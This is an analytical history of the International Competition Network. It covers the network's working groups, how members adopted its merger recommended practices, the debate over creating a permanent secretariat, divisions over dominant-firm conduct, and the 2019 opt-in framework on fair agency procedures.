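Members created a cartel working group at the Seoul conference in April 2004. Its main product was the *Anti-Cartel Enforcement Manual*, which collects the methods that investigators in different countries use. The group did not try to turn these methods into recommended practices, because national laws on evidence and criminal procedure differ too much. The first chapters, on searches and leniency programmes, appeared in June 2005. The group added chapters on digital evidence in 2006, opening a case in 2007 and interviewing in 2008, and revised the chapter on searches in 2009.

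A manual of this kind suits a network without staff because investigators can write a chapter largely from their own experience, and members do not have to agree that one method is best. A new agency can pick the method that fits its law. According to Coppola, more than a third of members told the network they had used the manual.

Advocacy was the other subject the founders chose in 2001. For the Naples conference, the advocacy group produced a 61-page report based on questionnaire responses from 53 agencies. The group found that advocacy mattered particularly in countries moving away from state control, where governments still owned many firms and intervened in most markets. In 2003 the group added model legal provisions and 164 pages of case studies. In 2009 it published a report on market studies, in which an authority examines how a whole industry works without accusing any particular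 firm.

Work on dominant firms started later because members disagreed more about it. Some resisted when the idea came up in 2005, and the unilateral conduct working group began only in 2006. It started with a comparison of national laws, which it presented in Moscow in 2007. Sheridan Scott, the Canadian official who chaired the network from 2007 to 2009, recalls in the Hungarian history that the plan was to define terms, not to write recommended practices. But by April 2008 the group had produced two sets of recommended practices, one on assessing dominance and one on state-created monopolies.

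The practices on dominance nearly failed. Agencies from older systems wanted to weigh all the circumstances before they called a firm dominant. Newer agencies wanted a shortcut, such as presuming that a firm is dominant if it has had a very high market share for a long time, because a full analysis would make enforcement too hard for them. The agreed text treats market share as an indication or a starting point, to be considered with other factors. Both groups could accept that, but it gives officials no threshold to apply in a real case. The 2007 comparison ran to 99 pages and the two sets of practices to ten, which gives a rough idea of how much the members could agree on.

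Fox (2011) concluded in *Linked-In* that the network had put down surprisingly strong roots but had chosen to avoid some controversial issues. The network's output in its first decade supports this. Its most precise rules cover filing procedure, where both agencies and companies stood to gain. Members shared techniques for dealing with cartels, since they agreed about the goal. They disagreed about the law itself on dominant firms, and mostly described one another's systems.

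Three other groups had narrower tasks. One worked on building up new agencies, another on regulated industries such as banking, and a third on telecommunications. The telecommunications group reported in 2006. Kraus and Coppola argued in 2004 that the network should dissolve each group once it finished its project, so that members could move their staff to new work. The International Competition Network's catalogue of work products later listed all three as past working groups.

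### Who did the work

The Hungarian history lists the network's products by year, usually with the working group and page count. For most of them, including the chapters of the cartel manual, it does not show which agency led the work or who did the writing. The few exceptions include an 18-page paper on merger analysis from 2002, which it attributes to the British Office of Fair Trading, and a 2009 study of competition law in small economies, which the Israeli and Swiss authorities led.

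Scott recalls that established founding agencies led the network for roughly its first five years. Hollman and Kovacic write that older and richer agencies had most of the skilled staff and senior managers that such work requires, and that without them the network "would collapse". They also report that Timothy Muris, who chaired the FTC from 2001 to 2004, committed substantial staff and money to it. These are participants' judgments rather than counts of staff hours, and several come from FTC employees, who saw more of their own agency's contribution than of others'.

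The content of the merger practices supports the same conclusion. Coppola, an FTC lawyer, writes that it may be no coincidence that the American and European merger systems conform to them in every respect. She attributes this to their authorities having more experience and having tried more procedures. That is plausible, but agencies with long experience may also mistake their own habits for good practice. But the text did not simply copy existing European law. When members adopted the practice on timing, the European Commission still required firms to file within seven days, and the EU later dropped that deadline to conform.

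So a few members, together with a group of private lawyers, acquired much of the influence that the founders had feared a secretariat would have. This was worse for the smaller agencies in one respect, because a secretariat's staff are at least supposed to work for all the members, while an American or German official has a national system to defend. It was better in another respect, because the people who wrote the rules also had to run merger reviews and would notice if a rule was impractical. They also did not always agree with one another, so no single agency could settle the text as easily as a secretariat might have.

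Smaller agencies also found it hard to keep up. For the 2005 conference in Bonn, the working groups produced 16 documents totalling almost 800 pages, all in English. An agency with thirty employees and a backlog of cases could not have studied them all, let alone commented on the drafts. Coppola acknowledges that members left a significant portion of the network's output unused, but adds that many valued the discussions that went into writing it.

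By 2007 the leadership was worried that the network would lose credibility if the same agencies kept running it. The Steering Group began to look for newer agencies to co-chair working groups with experienced ones, so that they could lead without carrying the whole burden. It also let each conference host choose a special project outside the regular programme. In 2008 the Japanese authority chose abuse of superior bargaining position, in which a firm exploits a trading partner that depends on it. Some countries deal with this under competition law and others under contract law, so members would have found it very hard to agree on a recommended practice. The 2025 rules go further in spreading leadership by favouring candidates for working group chair that have not recently held a leading position.

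Lewis thinks developing countries gained a great deal from the network in these years. He also remembers that they had to fight for a place on its agenda, with help from friends in richer agencies.

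## 2002 to 2015: whether members adopted the recommendations

By 2011 more than two-thirds of the 87 ICN members with merger control had moved their rules closer to the network's recommended practices, according to Coppola's *ICN Best Practice* (2011). But in a chapter of Lugard's *The International Competition Network at Ten* (2011), Coppola and her FTC colleague Cynthia Lagdameo estimated that only about a quarter of these members met all of the first four practices, which cover a merger's link to the reviewing country, filing thresholds, the timing of filing and review periods.

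Most of the systematic evidence concerns merger procedure, because anyone can read a merger law and see whether it sets a filing deadline. It is much harder to check whether investigators interview witnesses better after reading the cartel manual.

### Counting the members that conform

The Merger Streamlining Group, a group of international companies, was the first to measure adoption. It commissioned surveys of competition agencies and private law firms in every ICN member jurisdiction. The first survey, in 2003, found "very mixed" compliance with the first three practices. The second, in 2004, covered four more, including those on review periods and transparency. William Rowley, who had led the bar association's work on creating the ICN, and Neil Campbell reported the results in *Implementation of the International Competition Network’s Recommended Practices for Merger Review* (2005) and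 concluded that implementation was still a significant challenge. But the practices were only a year or two old, so few legislatures could have acted on them.

The ICN started its own study in 2004. A project group under Coppola collected information on 53 member jurisdictions from laws and other sources, and checked most of it with local lawyers or officials. The ICN (2005) reported that 46% of member jurisdictions with merger laws had made or proposed changes that brought them closer to the practices. This figure includes bills that legislatures had not yet passed. The group could find out for only 14 of the 53 jurisdictions whether they had considered reforms specifically to comply better with the practices, and seven of those had not.

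Two larger surveys, which Anderson and Culliford compare in *Surveying the Surveys* (2021), relied on members' own answers. In 2006 and 2007, 57 members answered questions about thresholds and timing. In February 2016, the merger working group asked all 100 member jurisdictions with merger control to assess themselves against most of the practices, and 80 had replied by April, according to ICN's *MWG N&P Recommended Practices Member Self-Assessment* (2017). Between the two surveys, Coppola and Lagdameo classified members' laws as they stood in February 2011, with help from FTC staff and private lawyers.

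All four exercises covered the practice on local nexus, but the results differ widely.

| Date | Who judged conformity | Coverage | Test | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2005 | ICN project group | 43 jurisdictions with data | Some local link, such as activities in the country | 81% |
| 2007 | Members themselves | 57 members | Substantial local link | 69% |
| February 2011 | FTC officials and private lawyers | 75 jurisdictions with compulsory notification | Material local sales or assets of at least two parties, or of the business being bought | 40% |
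| Early 2016 | Members themselves | 80 jurisdictions | Substantial local link, meaning local activities of both parties or of the business being bought | 91% |

These percentages do not form a trend, because both the test and the people applying it changed each time. The lowest figure comes from outsiders who applied a strict test, and the highest from members assessing themselves. The highest figure is too high by its survey's own definition, because 38% of respondents said that the buyer's local activities could trigger a filing even if the business being bought had no local sales or assets. At most 62% could therefore have conformed. Some officials probably answered in good faith, since a threshold that counts the buyer's domestic sales does look local.

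Coppola counted 39 conforming members in her July 2011 article, nine more than the chapter's 30. The chapter left out the nine jurisdictions with voluntary notification, so she may have added them.

Respondents also reported improvement on narrower questions, which leave less room for a generous answer. The share that let firms file on a good-faith intention to merge rose from 57% in 2007 to 81% in 2016. Among countries that make firms wait for clearance, the share without a filing deadline rose from 59% to 81%. Use of objective thresholds rose only from 66% to 70%. The group of respondents changed between the two years, so some of each change may come from who answered. No respondent in 2016 conformed to every practice surveyed, and individual scores ranged from 34% to 95%.

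The ICN also asked members whether they used the practices, which is an easier test to pass. In 2008, 77% of 53 respondents said they did. In 2010, about 60% of 54 respondents said the practices had already contributed to a change in their merger rules. The network had 87 members with merger control in early 2011, so a large minority of those agencies had not replied. Agencies that used the practices were presumably more likely to reply.

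### What changed in the first decade

Coppola and Lagdameo also counted reforms since the ICN's creation. Sixteen jurisdictions abolished thresholds that worldwide sales or assets alone could trigger, and fourteen abolished filing deadlines. The practice on review periods had the most effect, and 27 members made changes that brought them closer to it. Officials told the ICN in 2005 that this was one of the easier practices to implement. An authority can often speed up simple cases by changing its own procedures, whereas changing almost all of the remaining non-conforming thresholds would have required new legislation.

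Thirteen members dropped thresholds that depended on market share or a similarly subjective test, but newer agencies' laws contained such thresholds, so the number of countries in which firms had to define a market before filing stayed almost the same. In 2001, 29 of about 60 jurisdictions with merger control had these thresholds. In 2011, 30 of the 72 with compulsory notification and usable data had them, so the proportion fell from about half to about two-fifths.

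### Three reforms

The European Union changed its merger filing rules in 2004. Until then, firms whose merger came under EU review had to file within seven days of signing a definitive agreement. The reform removed that deadline and allowed firms to file as soon as they could show a good-faith intention to merge. Both changes match the ICN's recommended practice on timing. Monti said in April 2003 that the Commission's proposals explicitly referred to that practice, and the Commission used the ICN's work to persuade national authorities to endorse the reform.

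This is fairly strong evidence, because the Commission gave its reason at the time, not years later in a questionnaire. However, the Commission was a founding member of the ICN and had joined in adopting the practice only seven months before Monti's speech. Its officials may have welcomed an international text that supported a change they already wanted.

Romania changed its merger notification threshold in 2003. Previously, firms had to notify any merger in which their combined turnover exceeded 25 billion lei, then worth less than €1 million. An emergency ordinance, which parliament later adopted, raised the figure to €10 million and added a second condition, that at least two of the firms each have more than €4 million of turnover in Romania. A large foreign company buying a tiny Romanian business would no longer have to file.

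The ICN's 2005 report describes the new test as based on the ICN's practices but cites no Romanian document that credits them. Romania was also preparing to join the EU, whose merger rules were another obvious model. Romania did not adopt all of the ICN's recommendations. In 2011 it was still one of eight members whose waiting periods did not end within a determinable time.

Brazil took longer. Its law required a merger filing when a firm's sales exceeded R$400 million, and the authorities counted worldwide sales. In 2005 Brazil's competition tribunal held in *ASC/Krone* that only sales in Brazil counted. The wording of the law stayed the same, but the new reading contributed to a 75% fall in notified mergers. The 2011 review still classed the Brazilian threshold as non-conforming, because one party's sales or a market share could trigger a filing.

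The Brazilian agencies had meanwhile drafted a bill and asked the ICN for help. ICN representatives visited Brazil in 2008 to support its merger provisions, and the chair of the Steering Group sent a letter of support in 2010. *Merger Review* (Askin 2013) reports that Brazil replaced the old test in 2011 and 2012 with one based on the revenue of two parties. The ICN had intervened directly, and the law then changed as it had recommended. But the OECD had also reviewed Brazil's competition regime and given consistent advice, and the agencies had consulted private practitioners while drafting the bill. The ICN was one of several supporters of the reform, which took about seven years.

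Changes like these can save an authority a lot of work. In the Czech Republic, whose authority said the practices had "really inspired" its new thresholds, notified mergers fell from 239 in 2003 to 56 in 2005. Part of that fall is probably due to the country joining the EU in May 2004, when the European Commission took over review of the largest deals.

### Why some members held back

ICN members are agencies and cannot pass laws. In the 2010 survey, 25 agencies reported obstacles to adopting the practices. Fourteen cited legal barriers, ten unfamiliarity with the practices, nine language, and seven a lack of resources. Some agencies also feared that if they asked parliament to amend one part of the competition law, it might reconsider the rest. The German authority may have reduced that risk by putting its new thresholds into a package of measures for small and medium-sized businesses.

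A few agencies also worried that higher thresholds, which mean fewer filings, would reduce their fee income or staff. In Belgium, Brazil and Portugal, bar associations or business groups opposed proposed reforms, even though private practitioners had helped to write the practices. Coppola and Lagdameo suggest that some opponents objected on principle and that others may have been concerned about their own revenue, since lawyers earn fees from filings.

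Israel kept its market-share threshold for merger notification, against the ICN's recommendation. Its authority had studied several years of past mergers and concluded that, without the threshold, too many potentially harmful ones would have escaped notification. The authority had no power to review mergers that firms did not have to notify. Poland abolished its market-share threshold to conform, but a Polish delegate later worried that this had been a mistake.

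Because the guidance is voluntary, Israel's careful refusal to follow it is at least as good a use of it as Poland's decision to conform, though surveys of conformity would count the first as a failure and the second as a success. The ICN can also learn from such refusals. At its 2011 conference, members who wanted to keep market-share tests were advised to apply them only where a merger increases the share and to combine them with a test of local sales or assets.

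### How much credit the ICN deserves

Hollman and Kovacic wrote in 2011 that more merger systems were following the practices, but that "the full extent of adherence" remained unclear. Kovacic was then an FTC commissioner and an ICN vice chair, so he had no obvious reason to understate the network's success. His FTC colleagues Coppola and Lagdameo published their counts the same year, which partly resolve the uncertainty by showing which members' laws conformed and which members had changed their laws. The counts do not establish how many of those changes happened because of the ICN.

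The two officials acknowledged that the ICN could not take full credit for the reforms, since many were under way before its members drafted the practices. They did not assess the practices' precise influence in their chapter, arguing that it mattered more to learn how reform succeeds. That priority is reasonable for officials who want more countries to reform, but anyone deciding whether to copy the network would still want to know what it added.

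The best early evidence comes from the interviews for the 2005 report. Coppola's group spoke to officials and private practitioners in 27 jurisdictions and published a table of the influences on reform in 19 of them. In four (Australia, Brazil, Israel and Mexico), the ICN practices helped both to prompt the reform and to shape it. In nine others, the agency consulted the practices after deciding that change was necessary. The table shows no role for the practices in the remaining six. The EU's merger regulation both prompted and shaped reform in eight jurisdictions, twice as many as the ICN practices.

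The list of countries that changed their thresholds also suggests that some were following the EU rather than the ICN. Coppola and Lagdameo name 15 countries that strengthened their thresholds by requiring local sales or assets from at least two parties, or from the business being bought. Thirteen of them were EU members by 2011. The EU is not among the jurisdictions that had to change their thresholds, so its test presumably met the ICN standard from the start. A country that copied it would have met the standard without reading the ICN's text. Latvia did roughly this. Its agency consulted EU rules and other countries' laws but not the ICN's recommended practices, and still introduced a local sales requirement.

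The ICN may have influenced other countries' filing deadlines indirectly, through the EU. The EU had the ICN practice in mind when it dropped its filing deadline, and many of the European countries that later dropped theirs may have been following the EU. Norway's agency was comfortable using EU law as a model because it assumed that EU law followed the ICN practices. A survey limited to direct use of the practices would miss this indirect influence.

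The OECD's role makes the ICN's effect even harder to isolate. The OECD's work on merger review informed the ICN practices, and in 2005 it adopted its own recommendation, which closely follows them. Its review of countries' experience with that recommendation (OECD 2013) presumably covered many of the same reforms. Agencies told the ICN that agreement between the two bodies helped them to persuade legislators. Uzbekistan's agency, for example, mentioned consistent advice from the OECD and the Asian Development Bank. If the combination persuaded legislators, there may be no separate ICN effect to measure.

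Most of the people who measured adoption had also helped to write or promote the practices. From 2006 to 2010, Coppola chaired the subgroup responsible for them. Anderson, a private lawyer, worked on amendments and suggested the 2016 survey. Agencies benefit from good results, while companies and their lawyers want fewer filings and so benefit from publicising the gaps. Both groups still report that laws moved towards the practices, so the general direction is fairly credible.

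Two academic economists, Simon Evenett and Alexander Hijzen, published a more independent study, *Conformity with International Recommendations on Merger Reviews*, in 2006. They used public survey data on 56 ICN members to measure how closely each conformed to four of the merger practices. They then tested 12 hypotheses from law, economics and international relations about why some countries conformed more than others. Certain economic and political factors seemed to matter more than legal and institutional ones, and the pattern differed markedly between the ICN's founders and other members.

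The study explains differences between countries soon after the practices appeared, so it cannot show whether the ICN caused any country to change its laws. It does suggest that better drafting or legal advice will not by itself persuade an unwilling government, because a country's economic interests and politics may largely determine whether it conforms.

Evenett and Hijzen also doubted that common practices would solve the main economic problem with national merger control, which is that each authority judges a merger by its effects in its own country. If two exporters merge and raise their prices, their home country gains much of the profit while customers abroad pay most of the increase. The home authority may therefore approve a merger that does more harm than good worldwide, and an importing country may block one that would be beneficial overall. Both authorities could do this even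 with clear thresholds and prompt reviews. The ICN practices can reduce the cost of filing, but they do not make an authority weigh the interests of foreigners.

Coppola reported that more than half of the members that had reformed their merger rules said the ICN's recommended practices had played a role. By a rough estimate, that is at least 30 of the 87 members with merger control, or about a third. In some of those countries, the role may have been only a supporting citation in a consultation paper.

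In a few cases the recommendations clearly had a larger influence. A Korean delegate told the 2009 conference that his agency had raised its thresholds "responding directly to recommendations from the ICN". Belgium's competition council used the recommended practices to argue against a proposal to bring back a market-share threshold, and Belgium still had none in 2011. A count of reforms would not include the Belgian case, because the council was trying to prevent a change.

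### Later measurements

Coppola and Lagdameo wrote in 2011 that no member had abandoned a conforming threshold. That soon changed when Germany and Austria introduced thresholds based on the price of a deal. These were meant to catch purchases of valuable young digital companies with little revenue, which the local-sales test misses.

Anderson and Culliford see the new thresholds as a step backwards. Firms have to value everything the buyer is paying and decide whether the target is active in the country "to a significant extent", and the two authorities needed more than 30 pages of joint guidance to explain how. Both lawyers advise on mergers, so they probably prefer simpler tests. They do not deny that authorities might need to examine these deals, but suggest a less burdensome alternative, which is to let authorities call in particular mergers for review.

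Outside merger control, some evidence comes from a late 2016 survey of lawyers about the ICN's 2015 guidance on how agencies should conduct investigations, including what they should tell the firms involved. Just over 240 of the more than 1,500 practitioners invited in 14 jurisdictions took part, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Practitioner survey results icn guidance investigative process 2017* (2017). They thought the guidance had succeeded in setting an international standard, but reported that case teams within the same agency did not follow it consistently. The survey is weak evidence of how common this problem was, because the Chamber lobbies for business and only about one in six of the lawyers replied. It does point to a problem that reading the law would not reveal, since an agency can have conforming rules and still apply them unevenly.

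Anderson and Culliford recommended repeating the 2016 merger survey every three to five years, so that the ICN could compare results and help the agencies that were furthest behind. Five years later, the 2016 survey still provided the most comprehensive data on the merger practices. The online self-assessment tool that had supplied its questions was out of date and no longer worked on the ICN's website.

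## 2010 to 2019: proposals for a permanent secretariat and the limits of consensus

John Fingleton, then head of Britain's Office of Fair Trading, chaired the ICN from 2009 to 2012. In 2010 he called on members to review the network's first decade and set goals for the next. The Steering Group then arranged individual interviews with almost every member and a conference call open to all non-governmental advisers, according to Sophie Mitchell's *A Clear Vision for the ICN's Second Decade* (2011). Mitchell was "ICN Counsel" at Fingleton's agency, so the agency was presumably paying at least one person to work on the network.

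### What members said and what changed

Members and advisers most often said they valued meeting one another and sharing experience. Agencies also valued the training and the legitimacy that taking part gave them at home. The ICN written work they mentioned most often was its recommended practices and other guides to good practice.

They also wanted the network to do more about cooperation between authorities. Mitchell acknowledges that without permanent staff, the agenda can drift towards the interests of large agencies, because they contribute more, and continuity is hard to maintain. The blog Competition Wave's rough live notes from the April 2010 Istanbul conference include a remark that it was hard to keep informed about outreach and technical assistance, partly because the ICN had no secretariat.

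The network presented its plan for the second decade at The Hague in May 2011, to almost 500 participants from 92 jurisdictions. The plan's four goals were to spread experience and best practice, propose common standards, support advocacy and help authorities cooperate (International Competition Network, 2011). All four were already in the founding Memorandum, so the important changes were in how members did the work.

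The Steering Group created more leadership posts and required agencies to take turns holding them. Fingleton (2021) recalls that rotating working group and project leaders doubled the number of members in leadership positions. This may overstate the increase in participation, because a new co-chair may do little while an experienced one writes the drafts. Still, a title gives an agency a reason to assign someone to the work.

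The reform did not extend rotation to the Steering Group, its chair or its vice-chairs, and ten years later Fingleton was still suggesting that the network do so. The Steering Group once had eighteen members with two-year terms and now has up to twenty-one with one-year terms. Members can renew those terms, so shorter terms do not by themselves bring in new agencies.

The network set up a support programme through which less experienced authorities could ask other members for help understanding and applying its guidance. It also began a series of training videos for competition officials. The first four covered the aims of competition policy, its main features, market definition and market power. Recorded lessons suit a network without staff, because an authority can show them to new recruits years later without asking anyone to send a trainer.

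In 2010 the advocacy group tried a new way of writing guidance. It presented a draft handbook on market studies, then spent a year inviting agencies that were doing such studies to use the draft and report what needed changing. This took longer than approving the text at once, but it gave the group evidence from people who had tried to follow the advice.

Fingleton's successor, Eduardo Pérez Motta of the Mexican authority, published his own roadmap in 2012 (O'Brien, *The ICN in 2012*, 2012). In 2015 the next chair, Andreas Mundt, started a check on progress. One plan therefore outlasted two changes of chair across three agencies, which is a fairly good sign for continuity. The check seems to have been gentle. Competition Policy International (2016) reported that the results reinforced the network's existing commitments.

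### The case for a permanent office

Hollman and Kovacic raised the question of a stand-alone secretariat in 2011, while the network's leaders were still reviewing its future. (The 2015 date sometimes given for their article comes from an online copy.) They admired what the ICN had achieved with people who all had other jobs, but doubted that it could stay so active without "a closer equivalent to a dedicated secretariat". They did not propose a size, a budget or a list of duties. They recommended that the ICN use its tenth anniversary to work out its running costs, including the time that members and advisers gave, and the cost of its future plans.

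The need for continuity was probably the best argument for a permanent secretariat, and the 2011 reforms made it stronger. When a working group's leaders change every few years, someone has to tell the newcomers what their predecessors tried and why they dropped it. The network relied on a few large agencies for this help. Canada's Competition Bureau, the de facto secretariat of the early years, took the lead in organising the Steering Group's conference calls even when the chair came from another country. Such arrangements last only as long as the agency can afford them, and Hollman and Kovacic warned that governments looking for savings tend to cut international work first.

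A permanent office could also have kept a list of ageing documents and reminded members to revise them. In 2022, *ICN's Vision for its Third Decade* still recommended that every working group review all its existing work, so revision had evidently not become routine.

Staff alone would not have solved this, because a secretariat improves the upkeep of old work only if that is somebody's main duty. The OECD and UNCTAD both had permanent secretariats, yet Hollman and Kovacic thought both organizations made too little use of their large stores of reports and experience. The next meeting or report was always more urgent.

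New agencies stood to gain more. The OECD and UNCTAD were better than the ICN at finding money to bring officials from poorer countries to meetings, and UNCTAD's competition staff worked mostly on technical assistance. An authority with one or two people handling all its international work may learn more from working with a patient adviser than from reading another manual.

But UNCTAD also showed the drawbacks of a poorly funded office. It had about ten competition professionals, only a few of them in full-time UN posts. It relied heavily on contracts of six months or less. It usually renewed them, but the uncertainty made it harder to recruit and keep good people.

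Hollman and Kovacic also wanted the network to measure its results better. They suggested a common method for reporting case statistics and perhaps a ranking of competition regimes by the standards each applied in practice. Until then the network had relied largely on interested parties, including private lawyers who did much of the work unpaid. Practitioners from more than 30 countries answered surveys that fellow advisers had designed, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ICN Practitioners Survey*, and the ICN used the answers in its project on investigative procedure.

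Permanent staff would have had less of a personal stake in good results, but they would still have answered to the agencies they were assessing. The OECD's peer reviews show this problem. An outside expert examines a country's competition system and presents a report to the other members. Hollman and Kovacic say the expert is usually frank with the agency in private, but the published reports avoid stating plainly that an agency's managers are incompetent or that a country's courts are corrupt. They still found the reviews valuable. An ICN office might have produced similar reports, which would have been more consistent than self-assessment but not completely candid.

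### The case against

A permanent secretariat's cost would have depended mostly on its size. In 2011 the OECD had roughly 2,500 staff and a budget of about €350 million, or €140,000 per employee. At that rate an ICN office with five staff would have cost €700,000 a year, about €6,000 for each of its 117 members. This estimate is rough because the OECD's budget also covers buildings, consultants and other expenses. A large authority could easily have paid this, but a small one might have had to give up a conference, and some agencies might have needed their government's permission to pay at all. If the rich agencies had paid for everyone, they would probably have expected more say in the network.

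Hollman and Kovacic compare the ICN, the OECD's competition committee and UNCTAD's competition programme to companies with largely the same shareholders. The same wealthy authorities decide each year how much staff time and attention to give each body. A permanent secretariat at the ICN would have competed for those resources.

As a partial alternative, they suggested that the OECD and UNCTAD supply the research that the ICN could not easily produce itself. This would have given the ICN some of the benefits of a professional staff without hiring any, but it would have depended on the priorities of the OECD and UNCTAD.

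The ICN's founders had worried about control of the agenda, and Hollman and Kovacic give an example from the OECD. Its secretariat had been pressing the organisation's committees to contribute to a programme on "green growth", and the competition committee spent part of its October 2010 meeting on the subject. Hollman and Kovacic feared that too many such projects would blur the committee's purpose. The example shows staff influencing what officials discuss, but the OECD has about 250 committees and groups, and its secretariat wanted a theme to connect them. An office that worked only for competition authorities would have had much less reason to press for such a theme.

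A more serious objection is that a permanent secretariat would weaken members' sense of ownership. Mitchell argues that agencies and advisers took part enthusiastically because, without a secretariat, they had to set the agenda, organise the events and write the guidance themselves. This is plausible, since officials who have argued over a text for a year are more likely to defend it at home, and agencies that can leave the work to paid staff may send more junior people. UNCTAD's annual competition meetings, which have permanent staff, tend not to attract heads of agencies. That may have more to do with UNCTAD's reputation and the fact that its members are governments than with its staff.

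Much of the resistance to a permanent secretariat was to an organisation far larger than the ICN needed. Kovacic, who took part in the early discussions, thinks members feared that any traditional secretariat would grow into a headquarters like the OECD's in Paris and become as slow.

But a few people could organise calls, keep the files and remind working groups about old documents without drafting any guidance. The case for such a small office looks stronger, because most of the objections concern staff who write policy. The remaining objection is that someone would have had to employ and pay the office's staff.

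The ICN did not create a stand-alone secretariat. Its announcement of the 2011 vision lists new training, support and coordination projects but no permanent office, and it is unclear whether the Steering Group ever formally decided the question. Members instead spread the work among more agencies. Mundt then chaired the network for twelve years, which provided much of the continuity that a permanent office might have supplied but kept the top post with one agency.

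### Where agreement on dominant firms stopped

A secretariat would have made less difference on the issue of dominant firms' conduct, which had already divided members in the first decade. Hollman and Kovacic expected that when such a firm has unfairly excluded its rivals would remain one of the harder questions.

The documents that members produced from 2010 followed the earlier pattern. At the Istanbul conference that year, they issued recommended practices on two parts of merger analysis, market definition and failing firms. They also issued a report on refusals to deal, in which a dominant firm will not supply a customer or competitor. In 2011 they adopted new material on assessing market dominance, according to the US Department of Justice.

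At a later annual meeting, members again adopted recommended practices for mergers, covering notification thresholds, remedies and efficiencies. They adopted a framework for analyzing exclusionary conduct by a single firm, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *International Competition Network Adopts Recommended Practices on Merger Notification and Review*. Such a framework can help officials ask the right questions even when their countries would answer them differently.

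Loyalty rebates illustrate why the answers differ. Suppose a hospital needs 1,000 boxes of surgical gloves a year. The dominant supplier charges €10 a box, but takes 10% off the whole order if the hospital buys at least 900 boxes from it. If the hospital buys all 1,000 from that supplier, it pays €9,000.

A smaller rival offers to supply 200 boxes. The hospital would buy the other 800 from the dominant supplier, but without the rebate they would cost €8,000. The rival can therefore charge at most €1,000 for its 200 boxes, or €5 each, without leaving the hospital worse off. If each box costs the rival €6 to make, it cannot match the dominant supplier's offer without a loss, even though its costs are well below the €9 the dominant supplier effectively charges.

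Authorities could agree on all these figures and still reach different decisions. One might approve the rebate because the hospital pays less today. Another might prohibit it because it shuts out an efficient rival, and the hospital may pay more once that rival is gone. A third might want proof that the rival could not win enough customers elsewhere to survive. They are weighing a certain benefit now against an uncertain harm later, and the risk of banning good discounts against the risk of permitting bad ones. The Boeing dispute centered on a similar disagreement over how much a disadvantage to rivals should count.

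The ICN tested this kind of case in 2011. According to a summary from PYMNTS (2011), Cynthia Lagdameo of the FTC and Charles Webb, a private lawyer, described what was apparently a mock trial about loyalty discounts, in which the judges and the jury reached different outcomes. They took this as a sign that it would be hard to bring jurisdictions closer together on the subject. One exercise is weak evidence about competition laws worldwide, but the participants were at least considering the same case.

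Fingleton's answer was "informed divergence". Where members could not agree on a common standard in the near future, the ICN would help them understand where and why their approaches differed. Mitchell argues that this makes the law clearer for companies and consumers and may help members agree later. This is a useful second-best result, but a glove maker that sells in fifty countries must still design a different rebate for each country or follow the strictest law everywhere.

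Permanent staff could have helped with the part of the disagreement that came from a lack of resources. Some of the newer agencies might have been more willing to give up the market-share presumption they had wanted if they'd had economists to consult. A secretariat could also have compared the results of past decisions, for example by checking whether prices rose after a rival left the market.

A permanent secretariat's staff could not have decided how much risk of wrongly prohibiting conduct a country should accept. UNCTAD's experience supports this view, since its professional secretariat did not prevent a weak compromise. In 1980 the United Nations unanimously adopted competition principles proposed by UNCTAD, but critics considered them too vague, and many countries then had no competition law through which to apply them. The ICN's gap on unilateral conduct remained, and members consulted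 for the third-decade review still put the subject among their top five for recommended practices.

### An opt-in agreement on fair procedure

Consensus was also hard to reach on how authorities treat the companies they investigate. A company may not know what an authority suspects until late in a case, or may not see the evidence against it. The US agencies had complained about such problems in international meetings for nearly a decade, according to Truth on the Market's *The Present State and Future Prospects of the International Competition Network (ICN)* (2017). The ICN's 2015 guidance on investigations did not cover hearings and enforcement actions, where the American concerns were particularly serious. The article suggested that differences between legal systems and agencies' dislike of being second-guessed might limit what the network could do.

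The US Department of Justice then proposed its own Multilateral Framework on Procedures. According to Global Legal Post, this proposal was the starting point for the ICN's Framework on Competition Agency Procedures, which the Steering Group approved before the 2019 annual conference. The ICN's framework set out basic principles that members had largely accepted in earlier documents. It added a way for agencies to declare that they would follow these principles and to question one another about them. The ICN had also been preparing fuller recommended practices on investigations for the 2019 conference.

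The International Competition Network's *ICN Framework on Competition Agency Procedures* is open to any competition agency, including non-members of the network. An agency joins by sending a registration form to the framework's three co-chairs. An agency that lacks the legal capacity to join this way can send a side letter instead. Each participant declares that it intends in good faith to follow the framework as far as its laws allow. If national law prevents a participant from applying a principle, it may register that as a limitation and still take part. A participant can leave by giving written notice.

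Some of the principles would make a considerable difference to a company under investigation. Participants undertake to:

- treat foreign companies no less favourably than domestic ones in similar circumstances;
- tell a company that it is under investigation, and on what legal basis, as soon as is practical and lawful;
- give it timely notice of the allegations, access to the information it needs for its defence and, where the authority itself decides the case, a chance to challenge the evidence;
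- let it choose a qualified lawyer, unless there is good reason to refuse;
- publish final decisions with reasons, leaving out confidential material;
- impose no penalty in a contested case unless the company can seek review by an independent court or similar body.

Other rules cover delay, confidential information and officials' conflicts of interest. Some clauses leave national law much as it was. For example, participants must recognise legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, but only in accordance with their own country's rules, so an agency does not have to give these communications more protection than its national law does.

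Participants can raise concerns with one another directly. Suppose an authority is about to fine a foreign manufacturer without having shown it the main evidence. The manufacturer cannot use the framework itself, but it can complain to the authority in its home country. If both authorities take part, the home authority may request a dialogue. The other authority must consider the issue in good faith, and the two then discuss it in general terms. Neither has to disclose confidential information, and the discussion stays confidential unless they agree otherwise. The authority that received the request decides alone whether to change anything.

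This is much milder than earlier proposals for handling disputes. The US advisory committee had suggested a panel of experts in 2000, and Hollman and Kovacic suggested in 2011 that panels of agency officials might give non-binding opinions. Private conversations mostly avoid the public embarrassment that a panel's opinion could cause an authority. That probably made it easier for agencies to join, but it also means an authority can listen politely and carry on as before.

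The framework sensibly avoided the need for full consensus. Willing agencies could go ahead without waiting for every ICN member, and those with legal difficulties could declare them openly. It made little progress on substance because its principles had to be fully consistent with the ICN's existing work. It added a commitment by named agencies, a contact person at each, and a procedure for asking questions.

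Member agencies do the administration here too. The co-chairs, who serve three-year terms, publish participants' names on the ICN's website, and they or one participant on their behalf keep the list of contacts. Within six months of joining, each agency must describe its procedures on a standard form and explain any limitations. The co-chairs put these forms online, and each agency updates its own. The merger group had used a similar arrangement for national filing rules. Participants are also supposed to review the framework at an ICN annual conference at least once every four years.

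Neither the framework's text nor Global Legal Post's report on its approval states the number of participants. Even a long list would be weak evidence of better procedure, because an agency that already met the principles could join without changing anything, and one that fell short could register limitations. The standard forms are more informative, but each agency writes its own form.

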